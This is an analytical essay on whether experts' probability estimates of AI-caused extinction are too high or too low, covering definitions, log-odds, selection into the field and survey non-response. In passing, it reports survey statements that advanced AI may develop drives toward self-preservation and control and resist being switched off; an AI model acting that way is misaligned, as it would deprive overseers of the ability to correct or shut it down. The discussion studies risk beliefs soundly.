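# Are expert estimates of AI risk too high or too low? Sources of systematic error

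## What it means for a risk estimate to be too high or too low

People who study or build artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will lead to human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This probability is informally called p(doom), and published estimates cover nearly the whole scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0% from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist; about 50% from Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend); and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If these people are all answering the same question, most of them are badly wrong. It is much harder to tell which ones, and whether experts as a group overestimate or underestimate the risk.

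The argument reached the general public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than the smartest humans and builds better versions of itself. His thread on X drew more than 170 million views within days, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote in a post quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade".

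Weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, many readers saw the number as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that stating a probability implies expertise, even though no field has a record of predicting such an event. Coxon had made the opposite complaint in his resignation post, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

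The number alone is not enough to tell whether Hubinger's "more than 10%" is inflated or cautious. A company with something to sell might welcome a frightening figure, and a careful employee might give the lowest figure he is sure of. Hubinger gave only a minimum, so his own estimate could be 12% or 60%. He called the risk from present models low but, as the news site MyJoyOnline noted, did not spell out how later ones would kill everyone, so nobody can check his reasoning.

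### One name, several events

Part of the trouble is that p(doom) has no fixed meaning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as the subjective probability that AI causes existentially catastrophic outcomes, and adds that the scenarios vary between speakers. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power or prospects. This covers very different futures, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three. Extinction means that every member of *Homo sapiens* has disappeared. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost any meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization, with no realistic way to regain it, though people could still be healthy and materially comfortable. Between the two, the paper places a collapse from which civilization never recovers, though some humans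 may survive.

An argument that AI could cause one of these outcomes may give little support to another. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a case for extinction has to explain why scattered populations in very different circumstances would all fail to survive or adapt. A case for disempowerment doesn't have to explain this. Some people do mean extinction specifically. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reserves "x-risk" for extinction by AI, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he means "the last human drawing the last breath".

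The press tends to report estimates of different outcomes as if they were the same. To show that others shared Hubinger's concern, Axios cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has given 10% to 20% for human extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who has given 25% for things going "really, really badly". Christiano warned that week of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but Chivers (2026) covered the warning under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Similarly, in 2023 Christiano told a podcast that there might be a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level, and also a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* used the 50% figure in its headline.

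Forecasts are also misquoted with the wrong deadline. Hubinger's decade ends in September 2036, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, has him predicting destruction by 2030, and the summary that heads the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* uses "this decade". The earlier deadline implies a much higher risk. If the danger were constant from year to year, 10% by September 2036 would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030, while 10% by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% by 2036. Hubinger presumably puts more of the danger in the later years, since he thinks present models are safe enough, so the misquotation would overstate his estimate for 2030 even more.

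Some estimates also depend on conditions. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported the figure as applying "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's post did not include that qualification. Others, such as Christiano, do state their conditions. He wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, which leaves open how likely he thinks they are to do so.

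Two people who agree about AI risk can give different estimates if they assume different conditions. For example, two researchers might both put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 50%. Both think that, once it arrives, catastrophe has a 30% chance under present rules and a 5% chance under a strict international regime, and both consider such a regime 80% likely. If the first is asked what happens if governments do nothing, the answer is 15% (half of 30%). If the second is asked what will happen, the answer is 5%, because it takes the likely regime into account. This would look like a threefold disagreement, although the two share every belief. People who disagree can also give the same estimate. One person may reach 10% by thinking superintelligence is certain and usually survivable, and another by thinking it is unlikely and always fatal.

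Some disagreements remain after all this sorting. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses of various sizes, up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Extinction would include the loss of a tenth of the population, so anyone who, like Hubinger, puts the chance of extinction by 2036 above 10% must also put the chance of this smaller loss by 2050 above 10%. Hubinger's estimate and the AI forecasts therefore cannot both be right.

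### The standard of error

Most forecasts are scored when their deadline passes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had expert forecasters define an event objectively, set a date and wait. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is human extinction. Nobody would be left to score the forecast if it came true.

Survival would not settle much either. Suppose humanity is still here in September 2036. A forecaster who had put the risk at 10% gave survival a 90% chance, and one who had put it at 1% gave it a 99% chance. Survival is only 1.1 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first, so it would be very weak evidence for the second. It would be strong evidence only against extreme forecasts. For example, survival is about twenty times as likely under the 1% forecast as under a forecast of 95%.

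Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, drew a harsher conclusion in the Scripps News article, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they do not become religious arguments. She is right that no single event can show a probability of 10% to be wrong. But that is equally true of a 10% chance that a particular bridge fails next winter, and engineers can still argue sensibly about whether 10% is too high by discussing the steel and the load. Estimates of AI risk have to be judged by the same standard. An estimate is too high if the evidence available when someone made it, properly weighed, supports a lower probability, and too low if that evidence supports a higher one, regardless of what happens afterwards.

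The evidence seems to support a range of probabilities, probably a wide one, rather than a single figure, and careful people could end up at different points within it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). In a BBC interview that Harford quotes, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and deny that such numbers can guide governments at all.

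We can still detect error in estimates without knowing the right answer. If researchers give a higher probability when a questionnaire words the same event differently, something besides evidence is affecting their answers. Something besides evidence is also affecting a survey's average if that average depends on who replied. Such findings are weaker evidence of error than a scored forecast, but they can show the error's direction and sometimes its size.

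Forecasts can be checked more directly when there are many of them and their outcomes become known. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single one. Harford hopes that we will be able to see whether the smaller events in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook happen, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and that we might learn something from them about the larger ones. How far accuracy in forecasting small losses carries over to forecasting extinction is an open question.

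### Bias, noise and a scale for both

An estimate can be wrong because of bias, which tends in one direction across many estimates, or noise, which scatters in both directions, and the two have different remedies. Even Hinton's own estimates vary: about 50% in *The Economics of p(doom)*, 10% to 20% in Axios, and 10% as "not unreasonable" on the BBC. Different questions or a change of mind may explain some of this variation, but a person with no firm method will also give somewhat different numbers on different days.

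Averaging estimates reduces noise but not bias. If a hundred people err independently, the typical chance error in their average is a tenth of one person's. Averaging doesn't reduce an error they share, such as one they all picked up from the same persuasive book. Shendruk, who calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", says that combining such numbers only turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. That is about right for shared errors but too strong for independent ones.

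Log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), are better than percentage points for comparing errors at 1% with errors at 50%. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the risk, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes it. In log-odds, the first step is 0.70 units and the second is 0.04, with 50% at 0, 10% at −2.20 and 1% at −4.60. Log-odds also suit the way evidence works. A finding that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not should triple the odds, which adds 1.1 units to anyone's log-odds, whatever their starting estimate. Treating a worthless argument as though it should multiply the odds by 2.7 therefore produces an error of one unit.

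A simple model of any published estimate follows:

**reported log-odds = well-supported log-odds + bias + noise**

"Well-supported" refers to the probability that the evidence supports, in the sense above. Take a report of exactly 10%, and leave noise aside. If the report is one unit too high, the well-supported log-odds are −3.20, which is a probability of about 4%. If it is one unit too low, they are −1.20, or about 23%. The same error does different things at other points of the scale:

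| Reported probability | Log-odds | Well-supported value if the report is one unit too high | Well-supported value if it is one unit too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 10% | −2.20 | 4% | 23% |
| 50% | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 77% | 96% |

A shift of one log-odds unit is not unusual. Shendruk kept Hubinger's 10% but moved his deadline from 2036 to the end of 2030, which shifts the estimate by about 0.9 units if the danger is constant over time. The reporting alone introduced that shift, before considering any error in Hubinger's own judgment. A literal 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, and no evidence could change it, so it is more charitable to read LeCun's zero as "too small to bother with".

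A reader can't solve the equation for one person, because only the left-hand side is known and the right has three unknowns. Estimating the bias requires outside information about how people come to hold and publish such estimates. Biases can also cancel. If alarmed people are more likely to enter the field, that might add a unit, and if they then soften what they say in public, as Coxon alleges, that might subtract one, leaving the published number about right despite both biases.

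### Error and action

Much of the September argument mixed up whether specialists overestimate the risk with whether the public and policymakers underestimate it. Both can be true, because specialists' reports and the beliefs of the public and policymakers are each compared with the well-supported value. If the evidence supported 4%, researchers who say 10% (the median in a December 2024 survey that appears in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*) would be too high, and a parliament that behaves as though the chance were one in ten thousand would be far too low. Superforecasters, who are chosen for their measured accuracy on short-range questions, give lower figures than specialists, but even if they are right, this would not show that voters worry too much.

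A risk estimate alone can't settle whether the risk deserves more action or less. The British politician Darren Jones moved directly from estimate to policy when he cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, as the radio site Gaydio reported. But even a high risk doesn't justify a policy unless the policy would lower it. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be over eight million lives. That figure depends on the size of the cut and hardly at all on the starting level. The starting level does matter if a policy removes a fixed share of the risk. A measure that eliminates one hundredth of the risk saves about 8 million expected lives when the risk is 10%, some 3 million when it is 4%, and 19 million when it is 23%. An error of one unit thus changes the value of such a policy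 by a factor of about two and a half, which could decide a close call about an expensive measure but would be irrelevant to an inexpensive one.

Low estimates need the same care. A reader commenting on Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters have surely allowed for the possibility that governments will ban or seriously curb AI. If governments then cited that optimism as a reason not to regulate, they would remove the basis for it.

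## Who becomes an expert on AI risk

Most people who make a career of studying AI risk decided that the danger deserved years of their working life, and most people who thought otherwise did something else. A journalist who asks specialists for their estimates is therefore asking people who chose the field partly because they already thought the risk was serious. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when something related to the answer affects who is in the sample. It could make specialists' estimates far too high even if every specialist is honest and careful.

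The research group AI Impacts, which surveys AI experts, applied this idea to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. According to its paper *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, forecasters may be noisy but unbiased and still make up a biased field if only the most optimistic, meaning those who expect AI soonest, enter it. The same reasoning applies to estimates of danger, except that the pessimists enter.

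### A model of entry

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. It assumes a large population of capable people who have not yet studied the subject, and whose beliefs about the probability of an AI catastrophe follow a normal distribution in log-odds. The centre is 1% (log-odds −4.60) and the standard deviation is 2 units, so about two thirds of people fall between 0.14% and 7%. The model also assumes that everyone above 10% takes up the work and nobody else does.

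The 10% mark is 2.4 units, or 1.2 standard deviations, above the centre. 11.5% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so about one person in nine enters. Half of that 11.5% lies above the median entrant, who is therefore 1.57 standard deviations above the centre. This corresponds to log-odds of −1.45, or a probability of about 19%.

A poll of this field would find 19% where a poll of the whole population would have found 1%, although nobody has learned anything. The difference is 3.15 log-odds units. The people who stayed out have a median of 0.75%, only slightly below the whole population's 1%. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the same point about forecasts of when AI will arrive, arguing that most of the bias should be in the selected group because it is much smaller than the group left behind.

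All the inputs are invented, including the 1%. The model also assumes that only belief decides who enters and that nobody's belief changes afterwards. Selection distorts more when people's first guesses differ more, and guesses about AI catastrophe differ enormously. If the standard deviation of first guesses is 1 unit, fewer than one person in a hundred enters and the median entrant puts the risk at 12%. If it is 3 units, about one in five enters and the median is 30%.

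The sharp threshold is probably the least realistic assumption. People also join a field for the salary, the problems or their friends, and someone who cares a lot about extinction might think a 1% chance of it is reason enough. One way to represent these other motives is to add a random amount, again with a standard deviation of 2 units, to each person's log-odds when they choose whether to join. About a fifth of the population then enters, and the median entrant puts the risk at roughly 7%. That is still seven times the population's figure, but the shift in log-odds has fallen from about three units to two.

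### How much of the gap is knowledge

Correcting the specialists' 19% all the way back to 1% would be right only if people's initial beliefs differed for no good reason. Some of those who start out worried have read more or understand the technology better, and they pass through the filter along with people who are merely gloomy.

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, found this problem in a collection of public predictions about human-level AI. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities) gave a median date 18 years earlier than other AI researchers, and about 85% of them were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. Optimists may have chosen to work on AGI. AGI researchers may also be close enough to the work to see what others can't yet, or they may underestimate how long their own projects will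 take, as people usually do. Grace concluded that the shapes of the two groups' curves couldn't distinguish between these explanations, because all of them would produce much the same graph. AI Impacts therefore treats the gap between the groups as a probable upper limit on the selection bias rather than a measure of it.

The threshold model can be extended to allow for knowledge. Divide each person's distance from the population's centre into a part that their evidence justifies and a part that comes from temperament or chance. If the two parts are independent and both normal, and knowledge accounts for a share *k* of the variance, then on average a fraction *k* of anyone's distance from the centre is justified. This gives a rule for correcting the specialists' median:

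**corrected log-odds = population log-odds + *k* × (specialists' log-odds − population log-odds)**

| Share of the spread that is knowledge (*k*) | Corrected value when specialists report 19% and the population 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 75% | 9.7% |
| 100% | 19% |

If half of the spread reflects knowledge, dismissing the specialists because of selection removes the whole gap and makes the estimate 1.6 units too low, and ignoring selection leaves it equally far off, at 1.6 units too high.

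Even the bottom row is slightly too favorable to the specialists, because people who find good reasons to think the danger is small have also gained knowledge, but in the model they don't enter the field. Even if everyone's beliefs were well supported by their own evidence, a poll of the field would reflect the alarming evidence and miss the reassuring evidence held by people who went to work on something else.

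The size of *k* is uncertain, but answers about other dangers give a hint. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis of whether faster science is worth its dangers, draws on a forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated many catastrophic risks. One question concerned asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events that might kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of this by 2100 at 0.14%, and the third least worried put it at 0.01%. Knowing about AI doesn't help much in estimating the risk from asteroids, so this difference of 2.6 log-odds units looks like general pessimism. The analysis suggests that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophe are more likely to seek out the subject and become specialists, who may then get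 little corrective feedback, while people who are too optimistic about it have no obvious reason to take up forecasting.

That is decent evidence that *k* is below 100%, but it isn't enough to determine its value. Some of the difference may reflect practice with small numbers. Experienced forecasters readily write 0.01%, while other people may feel that 0.1% is already practically zero. This would make the groups' estimates differ much more for asteroids than for a risk they put at 10%.

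Selection also affects forecasters, because one who came to fear AI might well leave forecasting to work on the problem. In the model, however, the median estimate hardly changes when the most worried ninth of forecasters leave.

### What self-selected groups report

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the existential-risk and AI safety communities, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and none was below 5%.

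In the threshold model, which assumes a sharp cutoff at 10% and no knowledge of the risk, the middle half of entrants' estimates runs from 13% to 31%. Selection alone could therefore produce a group much like the summit's respondents, though with fewer very high estimates. About 3% of the model's entrants give 70% or more, compared with 15% of the summit's respondents. Well-informed people facing a real risk of 25% could also give the same answers as the summit's respondents. The resemblance means only that a median of 25% from such a group is much weaker evidence of a 25% risk than it first appears.

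The summit's respondents were also selected in several stages, since they had entered the field, received an invitation, attended the meeting, answered the questions and agreed to publication. Critics objected that the guests came largely from one intellectual circle, and that researchers who worry mainly about the present harms of AI would be unlikely to attend an event with that name. Expectations about timing probably also affect who enters the field, since people who think AGI is far away have less reason to work on its dangers now. Of the summit's respondents, 73% gave at least even odds that by 2035 AI could fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy.

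An older survey better shows the differences within the field. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and 44 replied. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. The other was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%.

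The answers varied by employer. On the question about AI systems' behaviour, respondents who named MIRI averaged 80%, and those who named OpenAI averaged 21%. Another survey from the same year, of 75 people from a wider set of organisations, found a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though its definition also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised the figure. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in that survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. The answer formats also differed, so staffing can't explain the whole difference, but neither median can safely be treated as the opinion of "AI safety researchers" in general.

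Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than 10% to a permanent and drastic loss caused by unsolved technical safety problems. On the nearest question in his survey, 11 of 19 respondents did. The other eight were working on AI risk while putting this form of it at 10% or less. Unless their estimates had fallen since they started, the real threshold must be lower or less sharp than in the simple model, which makes the selection effect smaller than three units.

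The highest median comes from the audience at a public lecture. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the same anonymous questionnaire before and after. Before Soares spoke, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was about 50%. A 2023 survey of AI researchers had found a median of 5% on a similar question.

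The wording accounts for some of this difference. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which the 2023 question had not done. They also set no deadline, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the summit's either. Within the audience, though, everyone answered the same question, and attendees also rated how much they had previously heard about the arguments. Sixteen had heard little or nothing, and 42 had heard a great deal or called themselves experts. This prior exposure had no significant correlation with the estimates they arrived with. The people who chose to spend an evening on a book with that title seem to have had high estimates whether or not they had studied the arguments.

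### Filters that lower estimates

Selection can also make AI researchers' estimates too low. Someone who believes AI may well kill everyone has a strong reason not to build it, and Kestin and Soares mention career selection as one factor that could bias AI researchers towards lower estimates.

The threshold model also gives a rough size for this effect. If AI companies hired from the same population and everyone with an estimate above 10% refused to work for them, the median among the builders would be 0.75% instead of 1%, a shift of only about 0.3 units. Excluding the most worried ninth of the population moves the median far less than selecting only that ninth. The mean would fall more, from about 4.4% to 1.7%, because the people who refused had most of the high estimates. AI companies would have to recruit only from the least worried ninth to match the three-unit bias among risk specialists.

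In practice this filter leaks. Some people join AI companies because they are worried and want to make the technology safer, and Hubinger works at Anthropic despite his own estimate. The filter does keep working after people are hired, however. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic's staff lost one of its more alarmed members, and a poll of those who remained would come out slightly calmer without anybody having changed their mind. (Pressures on the people who stay are a separate matter.)

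People can also keep a low estimate because they never examine it. An AI researcher who finds the idea of extinction silly when they first hear it has no reason to read further, yet still counts as an AI expert in surveys. Risk specialists have at least encountered the objections to their view, although they may have started with too high an estimate. If reading the arguments would have raised the sceptics' estimates, broad surveys of AI researchers will produce estimates that are too low.

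### Does reading about the risk raise concern?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether sceptical experts are simply unfamiliar with the case for concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and analysed 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study, so they too were a narrow group.

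Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off if they behaved badly, and talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution. The clusters overlapped. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so some people must have agreed with both statements.

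Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's abstract says 21% "had heard of" the idea, which understates how far the term had spread. People who knew the vocabulary were more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than ourselves, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

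Field suggests that people may be sceptical more because they don't know the AI safety literature than because they reject its premises. If so, education would raise the sceptics' estimates, and their current low estimates deserve less weight. But sceptics would also know less of the literature if people read about AI safety because they are already worried. The vocabulary is also a questionable test of knowledge. Another of Field's terms, coherent extrapolated volition, comes from a 2004 paper by Yudkowsky, and knowing it may mostly reflect a person's social circle. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could attribute their concern to a lack of knowledge too.

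The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated is also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Much of the correlation could come from the safety researchers, who numbered about ten at most. Their agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If their familiarity was about two standard deviations above everyone else's, they would produce the whole correlation even if familiarity made no difference to the belief among the other hundred respondents.

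Experiments are better suited to testing cause, and Field included one. Respondents read a randomly assigned passage and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase could have been due to chance. Only 87 people completed this part, roughly 20 for each passage, and they read for less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

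People at the Harvard event had about an hour with the arguments, and their estimates did move. Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. Still, it seems that hearing the case for alarm can raise a newcomer's estimate, so Field's explanation could be partly right. Whether the newcomers gained knowledge or were merely persuaded depends on how good the case is, which a before-and-after survey can't measure.

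A comment on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to quoting surveys of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI without mentioning selection effects. It compares this to citing specialists in the philosophy of religion as evidence that most philosophers believe in God. In one survey, 16% of 1,803 philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 69% of the 101 who specialised in philosophy of religion. Studying the arguments closely may lead people to believe in God, or believers may be more likely to choose the subject.

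De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked philosophers of religion, among other things, what had led them to specialise and whether their religious beliefs had changed since they became philosophers. One commentator analysed answers to questions of this kind and found that most respondents had been theists before they took up the subject, and that more had since moved towards atheism or agnosticism than towards theism. The surplus of believers in that field therefore seems to come from who enters it, and study has, if anything, reduced that surplus.

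AI risk may not work the same way, but specialists could answer the same two questions about their own estimates. De Cruz warns that such self-reports probably understate the influence of background, because philosophers like to think of themselves as guided by argument. AI researchers may do the same. A more reliable method would be to record newcomers' estimates when they enter the field and ask them again some years later, including those who have left.

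## Who answers the surveys

Risk specialists chose their field partly because they were worried, so AI Impacts surveys AI researchers in general. It ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, contacting people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Most of these researchers work on something other than risk. Most also don't reply, and the published median is based only on those who do.

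### From invitation to median

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, although the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of six venues, including NeurIPS. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

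The main risk question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Other respondents, chosen at random, got one of two variants. One was limited to 100 years, and the other covered only humans failing to control AI. Across the 1,489 answers to all three versions, 51% of researchers put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

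Earlier medians were mostly lower:

| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Medians on the extinction-related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5%, 5% and 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5%, 5%, 5% and 10% |
| 2024 | 1,580 analysed | 10% | 10% on the main question |

The 2016 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the question was slightly different. It concerned the chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example. (AI Impacts' website calls the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 wave was larger.)

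On the main question, the median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, a rise of 0.75 log-odds units. That probably exaggerates the change in opinion. People answer such questions in round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10% and few are in between. The median can therefore jump from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents who say 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%. The mean, which Kestin and Soares note was 16.2% in 2023, rose by only about two percentage points. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reported the 2023 results, found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. The 2024 share, 51%, is within that range.

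The response rate also fell by a third between the two waves, so even the small rise in the mean could come from a change in who replied.

### How strong the bias would have to be

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that ESPAI may have this bias, because many AI researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk and so may not have opened the survey. A January 2024 *Scientific American* article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a similar concern about alarmist bias.

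This bias depends on how much more often one side replies than the other. A low response rate doesn't produce it by itself. If the 10% who reply are a random tenth, their median is as good as that of any other random sample of the same size. One can calculate how large the difference in reply rates would have to be to produce a given bias.

Call a researcher "concerned" if they would give at least 10%. Let *t* be the true share of concerned researchers among everyone invited, *s* their share among respondents, and *r* the number of times more often they respond than the rest. Every concerned researcher then counts *r* times as much in the sample as an unconcerned one, so *s*/(1 − *s*) equals *r* times *t*/(1 − *t*). Rearranged, this gives:

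**r = [s/(1 − s)] ÷ [t/(1 − t)]**

Suppose 30% of all researchers are concerned, but the survey finds 51%. The odds that a researcher is concerned are then 0.51/0.49, or 1.04, among respondents and 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, among all researchers. Dividing the first by the second shows that concerned researchers would have to respond about 2.4 times as often as the others.

The table repeats the calculation for other true shares and adds the response rates each would require, given that about 10% of people replied overall. The last column estimates what the median would have been if everyone had answered. It assumes opinions follow a normal distribution in log-odds with a standard deviation of 1.6 units, the spread implied by 51% of answers being at least 10% and 26% being at least 25%.

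| True share giving 10% or more | Required response ratio | Response rate, concerned | Response rate, others | Approximate true median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.3 | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| 40% | 1.6 | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| 30% | 2.4 | 18% | 7% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 26% | 6% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 9.4 | 53% | 6% | 1.3% |

If concerned researchers were 2.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, the published median would be about 0.9 log-odds units too high. For the true median to be close to 1%, the difference would have to be far greater, with more than half of the concerned researchers replying and only about one in eighteen of the rest.

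Based on the response counts alone, the share of invited researchers who are concerned could be anywhere from 5%, if every concerned researcher replied, to 95%, if everyone who didn't reply is concerned. Narrowing this range requires evidence about why people reply.

### Katja Grace's defence

Grace (2025), who has led all four waves, answers the critics in detail in *FAQ*, using figures mostly from 2023. Some of the criticism rests on a misreading. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question, so only about a quarter answered the one with a 100-year limit. That can make it look as though the others skipped the subject, but at least 95% of respondents answered each of the two types of question that mention extinction.

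Unconcerned people also did not leave in large numbers once they saw what the survey was about. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page. Grace shows that the 2023 medians would still have been 5% even if all the missing people had been the least concerned. About another 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If we add them back and assume that they all would have said less than 10%, a 51% share of respondents saying 10% or more would fall to 43%.

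These numbers cover only people who opened the survey. In 2023 that was roughly 3,500 of the 20,000 invited, so more than 16,000 never saw the questions. Grace argues that they had little to react to, because the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Recipients were also offered payment, which should attract some people who don't care about the topic. Some might have recognised the senders as linked to the AI safety community. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, and found no systematic difference in response rates. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

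The invitation was vague, so probably few people stayed away because they expected questions about extinction. But a milder form of selection remains, because a researcher who thinks AI will soon change everything has more reason to spend 15 minutes answering questions about its future than one who thinks of it as a set of useful statistical tools. The first researcher is also more likely to think that AI could be catastrophic, since a technology has to be powerful to be that dangerous.

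Grace's best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who chose "a little" or "very little", which meant the topic had come up in a few conversations at most, gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to take a survey to warn others about it, so campaigners probably don't explain the 2023 median of 5%.

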